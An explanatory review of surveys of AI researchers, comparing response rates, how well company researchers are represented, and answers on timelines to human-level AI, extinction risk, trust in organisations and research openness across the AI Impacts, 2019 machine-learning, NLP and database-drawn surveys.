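The 2016 medians for good and bad outcomes come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2022 the team wrote to only half the authors because it shared the address list with another survey. Zhang and colleagues had used the same two conferences for their 2019 survey.

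The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in the six years to 2022. It then fell by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported the 2022 survey's forecast as 2059, and later changes to the code and data cleaning moved it by a year.

Opinion on the risks changed less than opinion on dates. The median chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in each survey. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, but about a quarter of the 2022 respondents did not answer that question, compared with 3% in 2023, so part of the fall could come from a change in who finished the survey.

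AI Impacts has since published results from the 2024 edition as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. Grace says in the FAQ that the 2024 mailing went to tens of thousands of people. If that means at least 20,000, at most 8% responded, about half the 2023 rate.

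### How the 2023 survey reached its respondents

For the 2023 edition, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The team found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). Messages to 1,607 addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working ones. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people, a response rate of 15%, and 95% of them finished the survey.

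AI Impacts compares this 15% with 4% for the University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, but the two figures were calculated differently. Finished questionnaires were 13.2% of all invitations for AI Impacts and 5.3% for the London survey, so the AI Impacts rate was two and a half times as high, not nearly four.

One reason may be that AI Impacts paid respondents. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes how the team first tested whether payment would help. They put the addresses in random order and offered the first 1,003 people $50 and the next 1,003 nothing. After four days the paid group had a substantially higher response rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the unpaid group. Respondents could take a gift card or a prepaid card, or give the money to charity.

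The survey took about 16 minutes, so the $50 payment works out at almost $190 an hour, but it probably matters more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid company researcher. The payment may have raised the number of academic respondents more than the number from industry, which would make the sample larger but less balanced. Comparing where respondents in the two pilot groups worked would test this directly, though the groups may be too small to give a clear answer.

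To limit self-selection, the team described the topic in the invitation as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. But the invitation also included links to earlier editions and some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so recipients who followed the links or recognised the organisers could guess more about the topic. After the pilot, the team gave the remaining recipients from October 15 to October 24 to answer and sent them four reminders.

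### Who answered

To see whether respondents differed from non-respondents, the team randomly sampled 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. They looked up each person's gender, region, citations, PhD start year and workplace in public sources, making a best guess where necessary.

Respondents and non-respondents differed most in where they worked. The share working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among non-respondents. Grace and colleagues report this ratio but not the two shares, so working out what it means for the sample requires an assumption.

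If 30% of the non-respondents worked in industry, the industry share among respondents would be 61% of 30%, or about 18%. The table applies these shares to the 18,459 people with working addresses. The 30% figure is an assumption, but it is plausible because about 26% of computer vision authors had a company affiliation in 2019.

| | Industry | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responded | 508 | 2,270 | 2,778 |
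| Did not respond | 4,704 | 10,977 | 15,681 |
| Response rate | 10% | 17% | 15% |

If nearly everyone outside industry is an academic, about one in six academics and about one in ten company researchers responded. The 10% rate for industry doesn't depend on the assumed 30% industry share, because changing that share changes the numbers of industry respondents and non-respondents in proportion. The academic rate would be 16% if industry made up 20% of non-respondents, and 18% if it made up 40%.

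The 61% is uncertain because it comes from two fairly small samples. With a 30% share among non-respondents, random error alone gives a range of about 48% to 78%. Industry is clearly under-represented, but the gap could be much larger or smaller. The team's guesses about where people work add some error, particularly for people who have two jobs or recently changed jobs.

Other groups were also less likely to take part. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invited authors in general, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Prominent authors more often have company ties, at least in computer vision, so senior people being busy may explain part of the low response from industry.

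The check covers only people on the invitation list, so it misses company researchers who published nothing at the six venues in 2022.

### Answers in academia and industry

If company researchers held very different views from other researchers, their low response rate would distort the results. But answers differed little by workplace on the questions for which Grace and colleagues published a breakdown. The median probability given for human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% in both groups.

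AI Impacts also asked everyone to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The table shows the median for each effect, by workplace and by where people took their undergraduate degree.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Industry | Academia | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| More good than bad | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
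| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more optimistic about the benefits and no less worried about the worst outcomes. Their answers look a little like those of people educated in Asia. If industry respondents were more likely to have studied in Asia, region could account for some of the difference between workplaces. The published medians don't separate the effects of region and workplace.

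Estimates of extinction risk differed more by region than by workplace. People who studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in Europe or North America. Those who studied in Asia also expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. The paper charts HLMI forecasts by region, time in the field and citations, but not by workplace, so the charts don't show whether company researchers expected HLMI sooner.

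Groups with equal medians can still differ substantially, because most people answer such questions with round numbers. Suppose 45% of one group answer 1%, 10% answer 5% and 45% answer 10%. In another group, 10% answer 1%, 45% answer 5% and 45% answer 30%. The median is 5% in both, but the mean is about 5% in the first group and 16% in the second. Means for academia and industry, or the share of each group answering at least 10%, would be more informative than the medians alone.

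The results still limit how far the mix of workplaces could have moved the headline figure. The median of two combined groups always lies between their separate medians. If both are 5%, the combined median is 5% whatever the mix, as long as each group's respondents are typical of that group.

### Comparing the conferences

The 2023 edition added four venues to the original two, and researchers who publish at the new venues might answer differently. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 only at the new venues.

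The choice of venue made little difference to most forecasts. The estimated time until a 50% chance of HLMI differed by about three months between the original and the new venues. For most tasks in the survey, the difference was less than half a year. The largest gaps were 6.3 years for the full automation of labour, which respondents put more than 90 years away, and 4.5 years for playing all Atari games better than professional testers. The new venues therefore can't explain why the HLMI forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023.

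This is reassuring about the choice of conferences, but it is a weak test of whether workplace matters, because all six conferences publish research papers, mostly by academics, and many people publish at more than one.

### How wording changes the answers

Wording had a much larger effect than the choice of conference. AI Impacts asked about the date of HLMI in two ways and assigned each respondent to one of them at random:

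- **Fixed probabilities:** in how many years will the chance of HLMI reach 10%, 50% and 90%?
- **Fixed years:** what is the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years?

People who answered the fixed-probabilities version put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who answered the fixed-years version put it 34 years away. People were assigned to the versions at random, so the two groups should have had nearly the same mix of academics and company researchers, and the wording must account for almost all of the difference.

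The published date of 2047 combines answers from both versions. Each respondent supplied three points, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The team fitted a standard smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, 24 years after the survey. Averaging curves instead of dates keeps a few "never" answers from pushing the result centuries into the future.

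The team combined the two versions in each edition, so the wording effect is a poor explanation for the change since 2022. Even the fixed-years version alone gave a forecast of 34 years, shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

An even larger gap, of 69 years, separates respondents' forecasts for HLMI and the full automation of labour, although machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every job too. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap exists. The people asked about full automation had to first consider four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem more remote. VentureBeat treated the HLMI forecast as the most notable finding of the 2023 edition, but a journalist who chose full automation could have reported a date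 in the next century from the same survey.

The extinction questions also show some inconsistency. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions, again at random.

| What the respondent gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
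| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The higher figures for loss of control suggest that people raise their estimates when the cause is described vividly. The mean of 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome is lower than all three means in the table, even though that category includes extinction. Respondents gave that answer while dividing 100% among five outcomes, which may have led them to put less on the worst one.

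These effects are large compared with the differences between academia and industry. A survey team that asked academics one version of a question and company staff another could easily mistake the effect of wording for a difference between the two groups.

### Criticism and replies

The 2023 edition attracted headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed that picture of the risk. Critics' three main objections concern the sponsors, the questions and the people who chose to answer.

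The money came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. A survey that finds widespread concern could help justify that work. AI Impacts replies that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. It also says that spending about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias while introducing bias elsewhere would be odd.

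This is a reasonable answer to the suggestion that AI Impacts changed its results for money, but less so to the concern that people who already worry about AI risk chose the questions. The better protection against that is the team's openness, since it registered its analysis plan in advance and released the questions and anonymised answers. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalysed the data and published code that lets anyone do the same, as announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

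Respondents who aren't used to thinking in probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Their answers may also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and co-authors in which the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The people who gave the lower estimates had first seen examples of other unlikely events. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many survey respondents also gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number.

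The other objection, which AI Impacts accepts, is that headlines that say "extinction" describe a narrower outcome than the survey questions did. The questions combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they were thinking of outcomes other than extinction. The 5% is therefore an estimate for both outcomes together, and the answers don't show how much of it is for extinction alone.

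Self-selection is the most serious criticism. A reader commenting on Grace's forum post about the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. With a 15% response rate, this could affect the results a great deal.

One of AI Impacts' several replies is that few people left when they reached the questions about risk. Of those who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. AI Impacts also considers a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% of respondents dropped out and another 5% skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers it received, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

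This reply works well for 2023 but less well for 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. It also applies only to people who started the survey. In 2023, another 492 people opened the survey but answered nothing, and about 82% of invitees with working email addresses never opened it.

A stronger reply is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI risk, so an excess of worried respondents can't easily explain the 5%. Only about 10% of all respondents had thought "a great deal" about these impacts.

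People who had thought more gave a median of 9% on the same question. The journal appendix is less clear about how this group answered the question on the long-run effects of HLMI. In one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but in another, people who had thought more gave a median of 5%. These are probably the same people, in which case at least one figure is wrong. Neither figure affects the result for people who had thought little.

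AI Impacts also doubts that many people responded because they recognised the organisers. In 2022 it sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its concern about AI risk. These versions all had response rates of 8–9% before reminders. However, Grace was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time and doesn't regard this as a careful experiment. She also expects recognition to be more common in industry than in academia, and points out that both groups gave a median of at least 5%.

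Some people may decline to take part because they object to the survey. In 2024, AI Impacts provided a link where people who didn't want to take part could explain why. Only 12 did, and two mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research. One objected to advocacy for slowing AI, and the other to long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Twelve people are far too few to estimate how common such views are.

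The FAQ discusses the low response from women and from people who had studied in Asia, but not the larger shortfall from industry. That omission is understandable in a defence of the 5% median, which was the same for industry and academia. The shortfall matters more for questions without a published breakdown by workplace. For example, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. Company researchers might well lean towards faster progress, and the split is so close that a modest difference between workplaces could change which answer is more common.

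AI Impacts acknowledges that it could do more to measure the remaining bias, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the answers change. If a larger payment brought in more company researchers, the survey would also measure their views better.

### How the forecasts have held up

In October 2023, respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, preprint) lists the tasks that respondents thought would take longest. The forecasts gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, or by about 2045, and a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by about 2050.

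AI has since passed several of the nearer milestones. AI agents can build a website that takes payments, and can download a language model and train it further for a particular purpose. Respondents had given each of these at least a 50% chance of happening by 2028. AI also improved quickly at mathematics after the survey. Grace and colleagues note that by July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

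Some AI Impacts forecasts have not been too late. For 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three editions, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than respondents in 2016 did. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hasn't arrived yet, and in the 2023 forecast, its chance of arriving by 2027 was only 10%.

The 2047 date therefore reflects what conference authors believed in October 2023, and newspapers shouldn't quote it as current expert opinion. The same applies to the answers on risk, because respondents gave them before seeing what AI can now do.

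More recent forecasts by AI experts have also underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. AI experts were more accurate than the public and than superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. Company leaders slightly overestimated progress. But a few chief executives are a poor guide to what thousands of company researchers expected, so this is weak evidence that people inside companies forecast better because they see more of what is coming.

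## Two community surveys: machine learning in 2019 and language processing in 2022

AI Impacts has published only a few of its survey answers by workplace. Two other surveys offer more. One covered machine learning researchers in 2019, and the other covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in 2022. Both closed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so they don't show what researchers think of current systems.

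### One survey, two response rates

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers about trust, safety, military work and publishing. They wrote to authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and to people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. The questionnaire took about 17 minutes, and one respondent in ten won a $250 gift card.

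Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) gives the same figures for the survey's questions on migration. But in their paper on the forecasting questions, Zhang and colleagues give a response rate of 20%, because they divide the same 524 responses by the 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences alone. They count the 2016 group separately, with 84 responses from 352 people (24%).

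These numbers are not quite consistent. The two groups add up to 3,004 people, not 3,030, and the 84 responses can't be both part of the 524 and additional to it. If the 524 includes the 84, then 440 of the 2,652 conference authors responded, which is 17%. If the 84 are additional, 608 of all 3,030 people responded, which is 20%. The true rate is therefore between 17% and 20%, close to the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in 2023.

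Writing to the 2016 respondents again let the team compare the same people's answers over time. The 49 people whose forecasts they could match moved their date for a 50% chance of HLMI from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that shift could be chance. The people who answered again also weren't representative of the original group. Only 14% had studied in Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't answer.

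### Who answered in 2019

The team used public sources, rather than survey questions, to find out where the respondents and a random sample of 446 non-respondents worked. A person could count as working in both academia and industry.

| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Work in academia | 80% | 68% |
| Work in industry | 35% | 36% |
| Do not work in academia | 20% | 32% |
| Currently enrolled in a PhD | 33% | 20% |

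The first two rows add up to 115% for respondents, so at least 15% of them had both kinds of workplace. For non-respondents, the minimum is 4%. Doctoral students with company internships may explain part of the difference, since students were more likely to respond.

People with no academic post were much less common among respondents than among non-respondents. Their share of respondents was about 63% of their share of non-respondents, almost the same as the 61% that AI Impacts found for industry researchers in 2023. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people outside academia include some in government and non-profits. The industry row alone would suggest that company researchers answered as readily as anyone else.

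Applied to all 3,030 people, the shares in the table imply that about 20% of academics responded and about 12% of everyone else.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for gender, region, citations and other traits, and found that academics were still more likely to respond. The coefficient for working in academia was 0.069, with a standard error of 0.017, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

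That coefficient, 0.069, probably represents a difference of about 16 percentage points between academics and others, rather than seven. The regression's intercept is 0.540, exactly the share of respondents among the 970 people in the analysis, and the standard errors are much too small for ordinary yes-or-no variables. Both suggest that the team rescaled each trait so that one unit is one standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.44 for a trait that about three-quarters of people have, and 0.069 divided by 0.44 is about 0.16. The resulting difference is larger than the gap among everyone contacted because the analysis included all the respondents but only some of the non-respondents.

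Zhang and colleagues conclude that they saw no "concerning levels of response bias", which is a generous reading of the workplace figures. They do acknowledge that a list of conference authors may underrepresent company researchers who work on products.

Company researchers may also have been more likely to stop partway. They made up 35% of all respondents but only 27% of those who answered the questions on AI safety and on autonomous weapons.

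### Trust in companies, governments and international bodies

The survey asked people to rate, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), how far they would trust an organisation to act in the public's interest if it could strongly shape advanced AI. Each person rated five organisations picked at random, so most of the industry averages below come from only 20 to 40 people. The last column includes a 95% margin of error calculated from the published standard errors.

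| Organisation | Academia | Industry | Industry minus academia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.17 | 1.77 | −0.40 ± 0.27 |
| European Union | 2.06 | 1.88 | −0.18 ± 0.31 |
| United Nations | 1.77 | 1.66 | −0.11 ± 0.31 |
| OpenAI | 1.55 | 1.21 | −0.34 ± 0.39 |
| DeepMind | 1.41 | 1.39 | −0.02 ± 0.37 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 1.54 | +0.13 ± 0.29 |
| Google | 1.40 | 1.25 | −0.15 ± 0.30 |
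| Apple | 1.18 | 0.87 | −0.31 ± 0.30 |
| Amazon | 0.92 | 0.63 | −0.29 ± 0.22 |
| Facebook | 0.56 | 0.74 | +0.18 ± 0.26 |
| US government | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.16 ± 0.28 |
| US military | 0.54 | 1.00 | +0.46 ± 0.42 |

Researchers in industry trusted technology companies no more than academics did. They gave the ten companies in the survey, three of them Chinese, an average trust rating of 0.92, while academics gave them 1.03. Both groups trusted scientific and international bodies much more than most companies, and trusted companies such as Google and Microsoft more than the US government.

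The differences for scientific organisations, Amazon, Apple and the US military are larger than their margins. Because the survey covered 21 organisations, about one difference would exceed its margin by luck. Luck would not usually produce four, so some of these differences are probably real. However, none of them passes a standard correction for 21 comparisons, so it would be a mistake to rely on any one of them. The US military result is especially weak because only 19 company researchers rated the military.

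Zhang and colleagues also compared trust across all the organisations together, adjusting for gender, place of work and place of education. Place of work had no clear effect, but people with a first degree from China gave ratings about 0.36 points higher than those with one from the United States.

These ratings are from 2019, the year OpenAI changed from a non-profit to a part-commercial structure. Pew has since asked American experts about their confidence in companies.

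### Safety, military work and openness

In the 2019 survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have more priority, up from 49% in 2016, although the 2019 survey defined safety research more broadly. Researchers in industry and academia gave almost the same answers. After adjustment for other traits, the estimated difference between them was less than 0.01 on a scale from −2 (much less priority) to 2 (much more). They also reported similar familiarity with the subject, at 2.31 for company researchers and 2.22 for academics on a scale from 0 to 4.

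In the questions on military work, respondents rated their support for researchers in their own country working on three applications, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support). In the questions on openness, they rated how strictly researchers should share parts of their work, from 0 (it doesn't matter) to 5 (they must share it every time).

| Question | Academia | Industry | Industry minus academia |
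|---|---|---|---|
| Work on lethal autonomous weapons | −1.31 | −1.29 | +0.02 ± 0.25 |
| Work on surveillance for intelligence agencies | −0.19 | −0.54 | −0.35 ± 0.32 |
| Work on military logistics | 0.48 | 0.47 | −0.01 ± 0.27 |
| Share a general description of methods | 4.81 | 4.80 | −0.01 ± 0.18 |
| Share algorithms | 4.35 | 4.06 | −0.29 ± 0.35 |
| Share code | 3.77 | 3.61 | −0.16 ± 0.34 |
| Share training data | 3.60 | 3.28 | −0.32 ± 0.33 |
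| Share the trained model | 3.54 | 3.05 | −0.49 ± 0.46 |

Company researchers and academics both strongly opposed work on weapons that choose and fire on targets by themselves, and both mildly supported work on logistics. Company researchers were more opposed to surveillance work. That difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for three comparisons, but other answers in the survey show the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 3, company researchers rated the importance of protecting data privacy at 2.71 and academics rated it at 2.50. For preventing AI-assisted surveillance from violating civil liberties, the ratings were 2.67 and 2.47. Company researchers in 2019 may well have been somewhat more worried about surveillance than academics.

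The survey also asked about Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to use image analysis in military operations. Google had decided not to renew its contract after some 3,000 employees signed a petition. Of all respondents, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it. Academics and company researchers again differed very little after adjustment.

The groups agreed about describing methods and reporting results, but company researchers were less insistent on sharing algorithms, code, training data and trained models. This fits companies' commercial interests, since competitors could use these materials directly. Zhang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. Only the difference for trained models is larger than its margin of error, and it would not be significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All four differences are in the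 same direction, so a modest real gap is more likely than none, but this survey is too small to establish it.

People with both kinds of workplace count in both columns, which makes the two averages closer. Researchers who work only for companies may therefore differ from academics more than these tables show.

### Whether company researchers expected faster progress

The 2019 survey also tested whether forecasts differed by workplace. It asked the 2018 conference authors when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060.

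Zhang and colleagues then tested which characteristics predicted a person's forecast. In their fullest analysis, academics expected to wait about 19% longer than others, but the margin of error ranged from 16% shorter to 69% longer. The survey therefore found no clear difference, though it could easily have missed a difference of ten years or more. The only clear predictor in that analysis was the wording of the question, and the researchers warn that even this result would not hold after correcting for the number of characteristics they tested.

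### How the NLP survey found its respondents

The second survey is the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) describe in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Respondents gave their own views on disputed questions and predicted how other researchers would answer. The target population was everyone with at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional society. The team counted 6,323 such people in the ACL's archive of papers.

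They didn't send invitations to everyone in that population. Instead, they put the survey on a public website and advertised it in several ways:

- an email to the ACL's members
- flyers and stickers at its 2022 conference in Dublin
- posts on Twitter, WeChat and Slack
- personal emails to 568 authors with at least eight recent papers

For each respondent, the team gave $10 to a charity of that person's choice. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 said they met the two-paper requirement, and the published results cover only them.

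The respondents make up about 5% of the target population, but the response rate is unknown because nobody knows how many eligible people saw an advertisement. If only 2,000 did, the rate was 16%. Without a list of people invited, the team also couldn't compare respondents with non-respondents, which Zhang and colleagues had done.

More respondents reached the survey through Twitter (37%) than through any other route, followed by the email to ACL members (21%). Michael and colleagues think reliance on Twitter was probably one of the largest sources of bias. It may also help explain why 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members, and only 8% were in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of members.

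Of the respondents, 73% worked in academia, 22% in industry and 4% in non-profits or government. Michael and colleagues believe that academics were probably over-represented, but they had no reliable figure for the whole population to compare with. The paper does not describe any weighting to correct for this.

The imbalance may be small among people who publish. Bosten and Kleinberg found company authors on 28% of NLP papers, and their share of all authors is probably smaller, so 22% could be close to their actual share. The two-paper requirement still excludes company researchers who rarely publish, and 62% of the industry respondents described their job as oriented towards publishing.

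### Industry influence and other fields

The clearest difference between academics and company researchers in either survey is in their views on industry's influence. In the NLP survey, 82% of academics and a smaller majority of industry respondents, 58%, agreed that private firms have too much influence over the direction of the field, as did 74% of respondents overall. Because there were only about 72 industry respondents, the gap of 24 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, but it is still well beyond what chance would explain.

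The other clear gap is on whether NLP researchers should draw more on fields such as linguistics and cognitive science. Among academics, 85% agreed, compared with 68% in industry.

Respondents underestimated how widely others shared both views, and Michael and colleagues considered whether the academic majority in their sample could explain this. A sample with too many academics would overstate agreement, making accurate predictions look too low. But this can't fully explain the gap on the question about other fields, where respondents predicted 53% agreement on average and 68% of industry respondents agreed.

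The mix of workplaces also explains little of the gap between predicted and actual agreement on the question about private firms, where the average prediction was more than 15 points too low. If half the target population worked in industry, agreement would still be about 70%, compared with predictions below 59%.

On some questions, answers differed more by other traits, such as location. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some meaningful sense, compared with 31% in Europe. The large share of respondents in the United States could therefore distort that result more than the share of academics distorts the result on private firms.

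Some answers also show that the survey took place early in the recent growth of AI. Of those who took a side, 30% expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak. Only 17% thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field.

### Catastrophic risk

One statement in the survey was that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. Some of those who disagreed objected to the comparison with nuclear war and would have accepted a milder version, so the 36% probably leaves out people worried about serious but smaller harms. Others objected to the idea that an AI system makes decisions at all.

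This 36% can't be compared directly with the median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. Someone might reasonably call a catastrophe plausible whether they put its chance at 2% or at 50%.

Michael and colleagues report that women (46%) and members of under-represented minorities (53%) were more likely to agree with the statement about catastrophe. They don't mention a difference by workplace in their discussion of this question. Workplace appears three times in their list of the ten strongest correlations between personal characteristics and answers, for the questions on private firms and on other fields, but not for catastrophe. The weakest correlation on the list is 0.19, so any correlation between workplace and answers about catastrophe can't be much stronger than that.

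That limit still allows a large difference. With 22% of respondents in industry and 36% agreeing overall, a correlation of 0.19 would mean a gap of roughly 20 percentage points between academics and company researchers. The two groups could therefore have differed on catastrophic risk almost as much as they did on the influence of private firms.

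## Surveys drawn from preprint and journal databases

A database of papers covers much more of the field than a conference list, which reaches only people who published at a handful of venues. Two survey teams have used such databases to find AI researchers. The University College London survey, first reported in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), took its names from the preprint archive arXiv. For a doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Bao used Web of Science, an index made up largely of journal articles. Bao, Calice and Brossard published some of the dissertation's results in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025.

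The London team chose arXiv partly because they thought it covered companies better than a journal index. If it does, company researchers should make up a larger share of the London sample than of Bao's.

### Two lists with nearly the same mix

| | London survey | Bao's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Source of names | arXiv, four categories, 2020–2024 | Web of Science, keyword search, 2010–2020 |
| Who could be invited | Any author, any country | Corresponding authors at US institutions |
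| When it ran | Summer 2024 | March and April 2022 |
| Invitations sent | 99,516 | 35,833 |
| Questionnaires completed | 5,318 | 2,352 (at least 80% complete) |
| Completed, as a share of invitations | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Universities | 77%, with research organisations | 71% |
| Industry | 23%, with the public sector | 16.5% |
| Government | Included above | 7.1% |
| Other | – | 5.4% |

Bao's reported response rate of 8% excludes 6,178 invitations that bounced, so it isn't comparable with the London team's 7.6%. Bao's completion rate across all invitations was somewhat higher than the London team's. Neither team paid respondents.

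O'Donovan and colleagues report that 23% of their respondents worked in industry or the public sector combined. The same two groups make up 23.6% of Bao's respondents. If the split between them is the same in both surveys, about 16% of O'Donovan's respondents worked in industry, or nearly 700 of the 4,260 people analysed. This estimate is rough because Bao surveyed only people with ties to the United States.

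These figures give no sign that arXiv reaches more company researchers than a journal index does. They don't rule it out either, because the two lists differ in several other ways:

- Industry's share of AI publications is about twice as large in the United States as in the world as a whole. A worldwide list that matches an American one may therefore be doing better at reaching companies.
- Bao invited only corresponding authors, the people who handle letters about a paper. On papers written jointly with companies, these are probably academics in most cases, as first authors are. A Web of Science list with every author on it might have included more company staff.
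- Bao's respondents gave their current position, up to 12 years after the paper that put them on the list. Some of those in industry may have written the paper at a university.

The first difference favours arXiv, the second favours Web of Science, and the third makes industry look larger in Bao's sample. Nobody knows how far they cancel out. A cleaner test, which would not require a survey, would take every author in each database for one country and one year and compare the employers listed on their papers.

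Paper counts give a rough idea of what an arXiv list contains. Company authors appear on a slightly smaller share of AI preprints than of computer vision papers. Reducing the computer vision author shares proportionally suggests that about 15% of arXiv's AI authors work only for companies and 8% have affiliations in both sectors. The 16% estimated for the London sample is close to the first figure, so the survey may have lost few company researchers through non-response. It may have lost a fair number if many people with two affiliations describe themselves as working in industry.

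### What the choice of database does change

Bao's list included many people outside computer science. The search covered six branches of AI taken from a standard textbook, and a paper qualified if it contained both a specific term, such as "random forest" or "robot", and a general one, such as "machine learning". A hospital study that used an off-the-shelf program to predict which patients would return could easily qualify. Only 48% of respondents worked in computer and information science, while 28% named engineering, 19% medicine and 14% biology. Some named more than one field. Bao removed the people who said their work had nothing to do with AI, about 5% of respondents, and those in the arts and humanities, which left 2,199 for analysis.

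The London list probably contains fewer doctors and biologists, because its four arXiv categories are all branches of computer science. But it may miss people who study AI's effects on society. For example, the London team's own paper is in a fifth category, Computers and Society, and wouldn't have put its authors on the list unless it was also filed under one of the other four. Conference lists have the same gap. AI Impacts didn't include conferences on AI ethics, which Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American are "top AI venues" for that subject. In Bao's sample, 16% of respondents worked on ethics or social impacts.

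Old addresses were also a bigger problem for Bao. About 17% of the invitations bounced, compared with 8% for AI Impacts' much newer list in 2023. A list going back to 2010 favours people who have kept the same address for a decade, and tenured professors are more likely to have done so than former students.

Bao checked for nonresponse bias by comparing people who answered the first email with people who answered only after one, two or three reminders. The check assumes that late respondents resemble people who never respond. Age, gender and job title didn't differ clearly between these groups, and Bao concluded that there was no overt self-selection. This is a weaker check than looking up non-respondents, as AI Impacts and Zhang and colleagues did. Somebody whose employer forbids answering surveys won't respond to a third reminder either, so a shortage of company staff could go unnoticed.

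Mitchell, who ignored her invitation from AI Impacts, suspects that junior people are more likely to answer emails from strangers. Bao's respondents were 45 years old on average, and only 8% were graduate students. This doesn't show that Mitchell is wrong, because students are seldom corresponding authors and few would have been on the list.

### Answers from firms and universities

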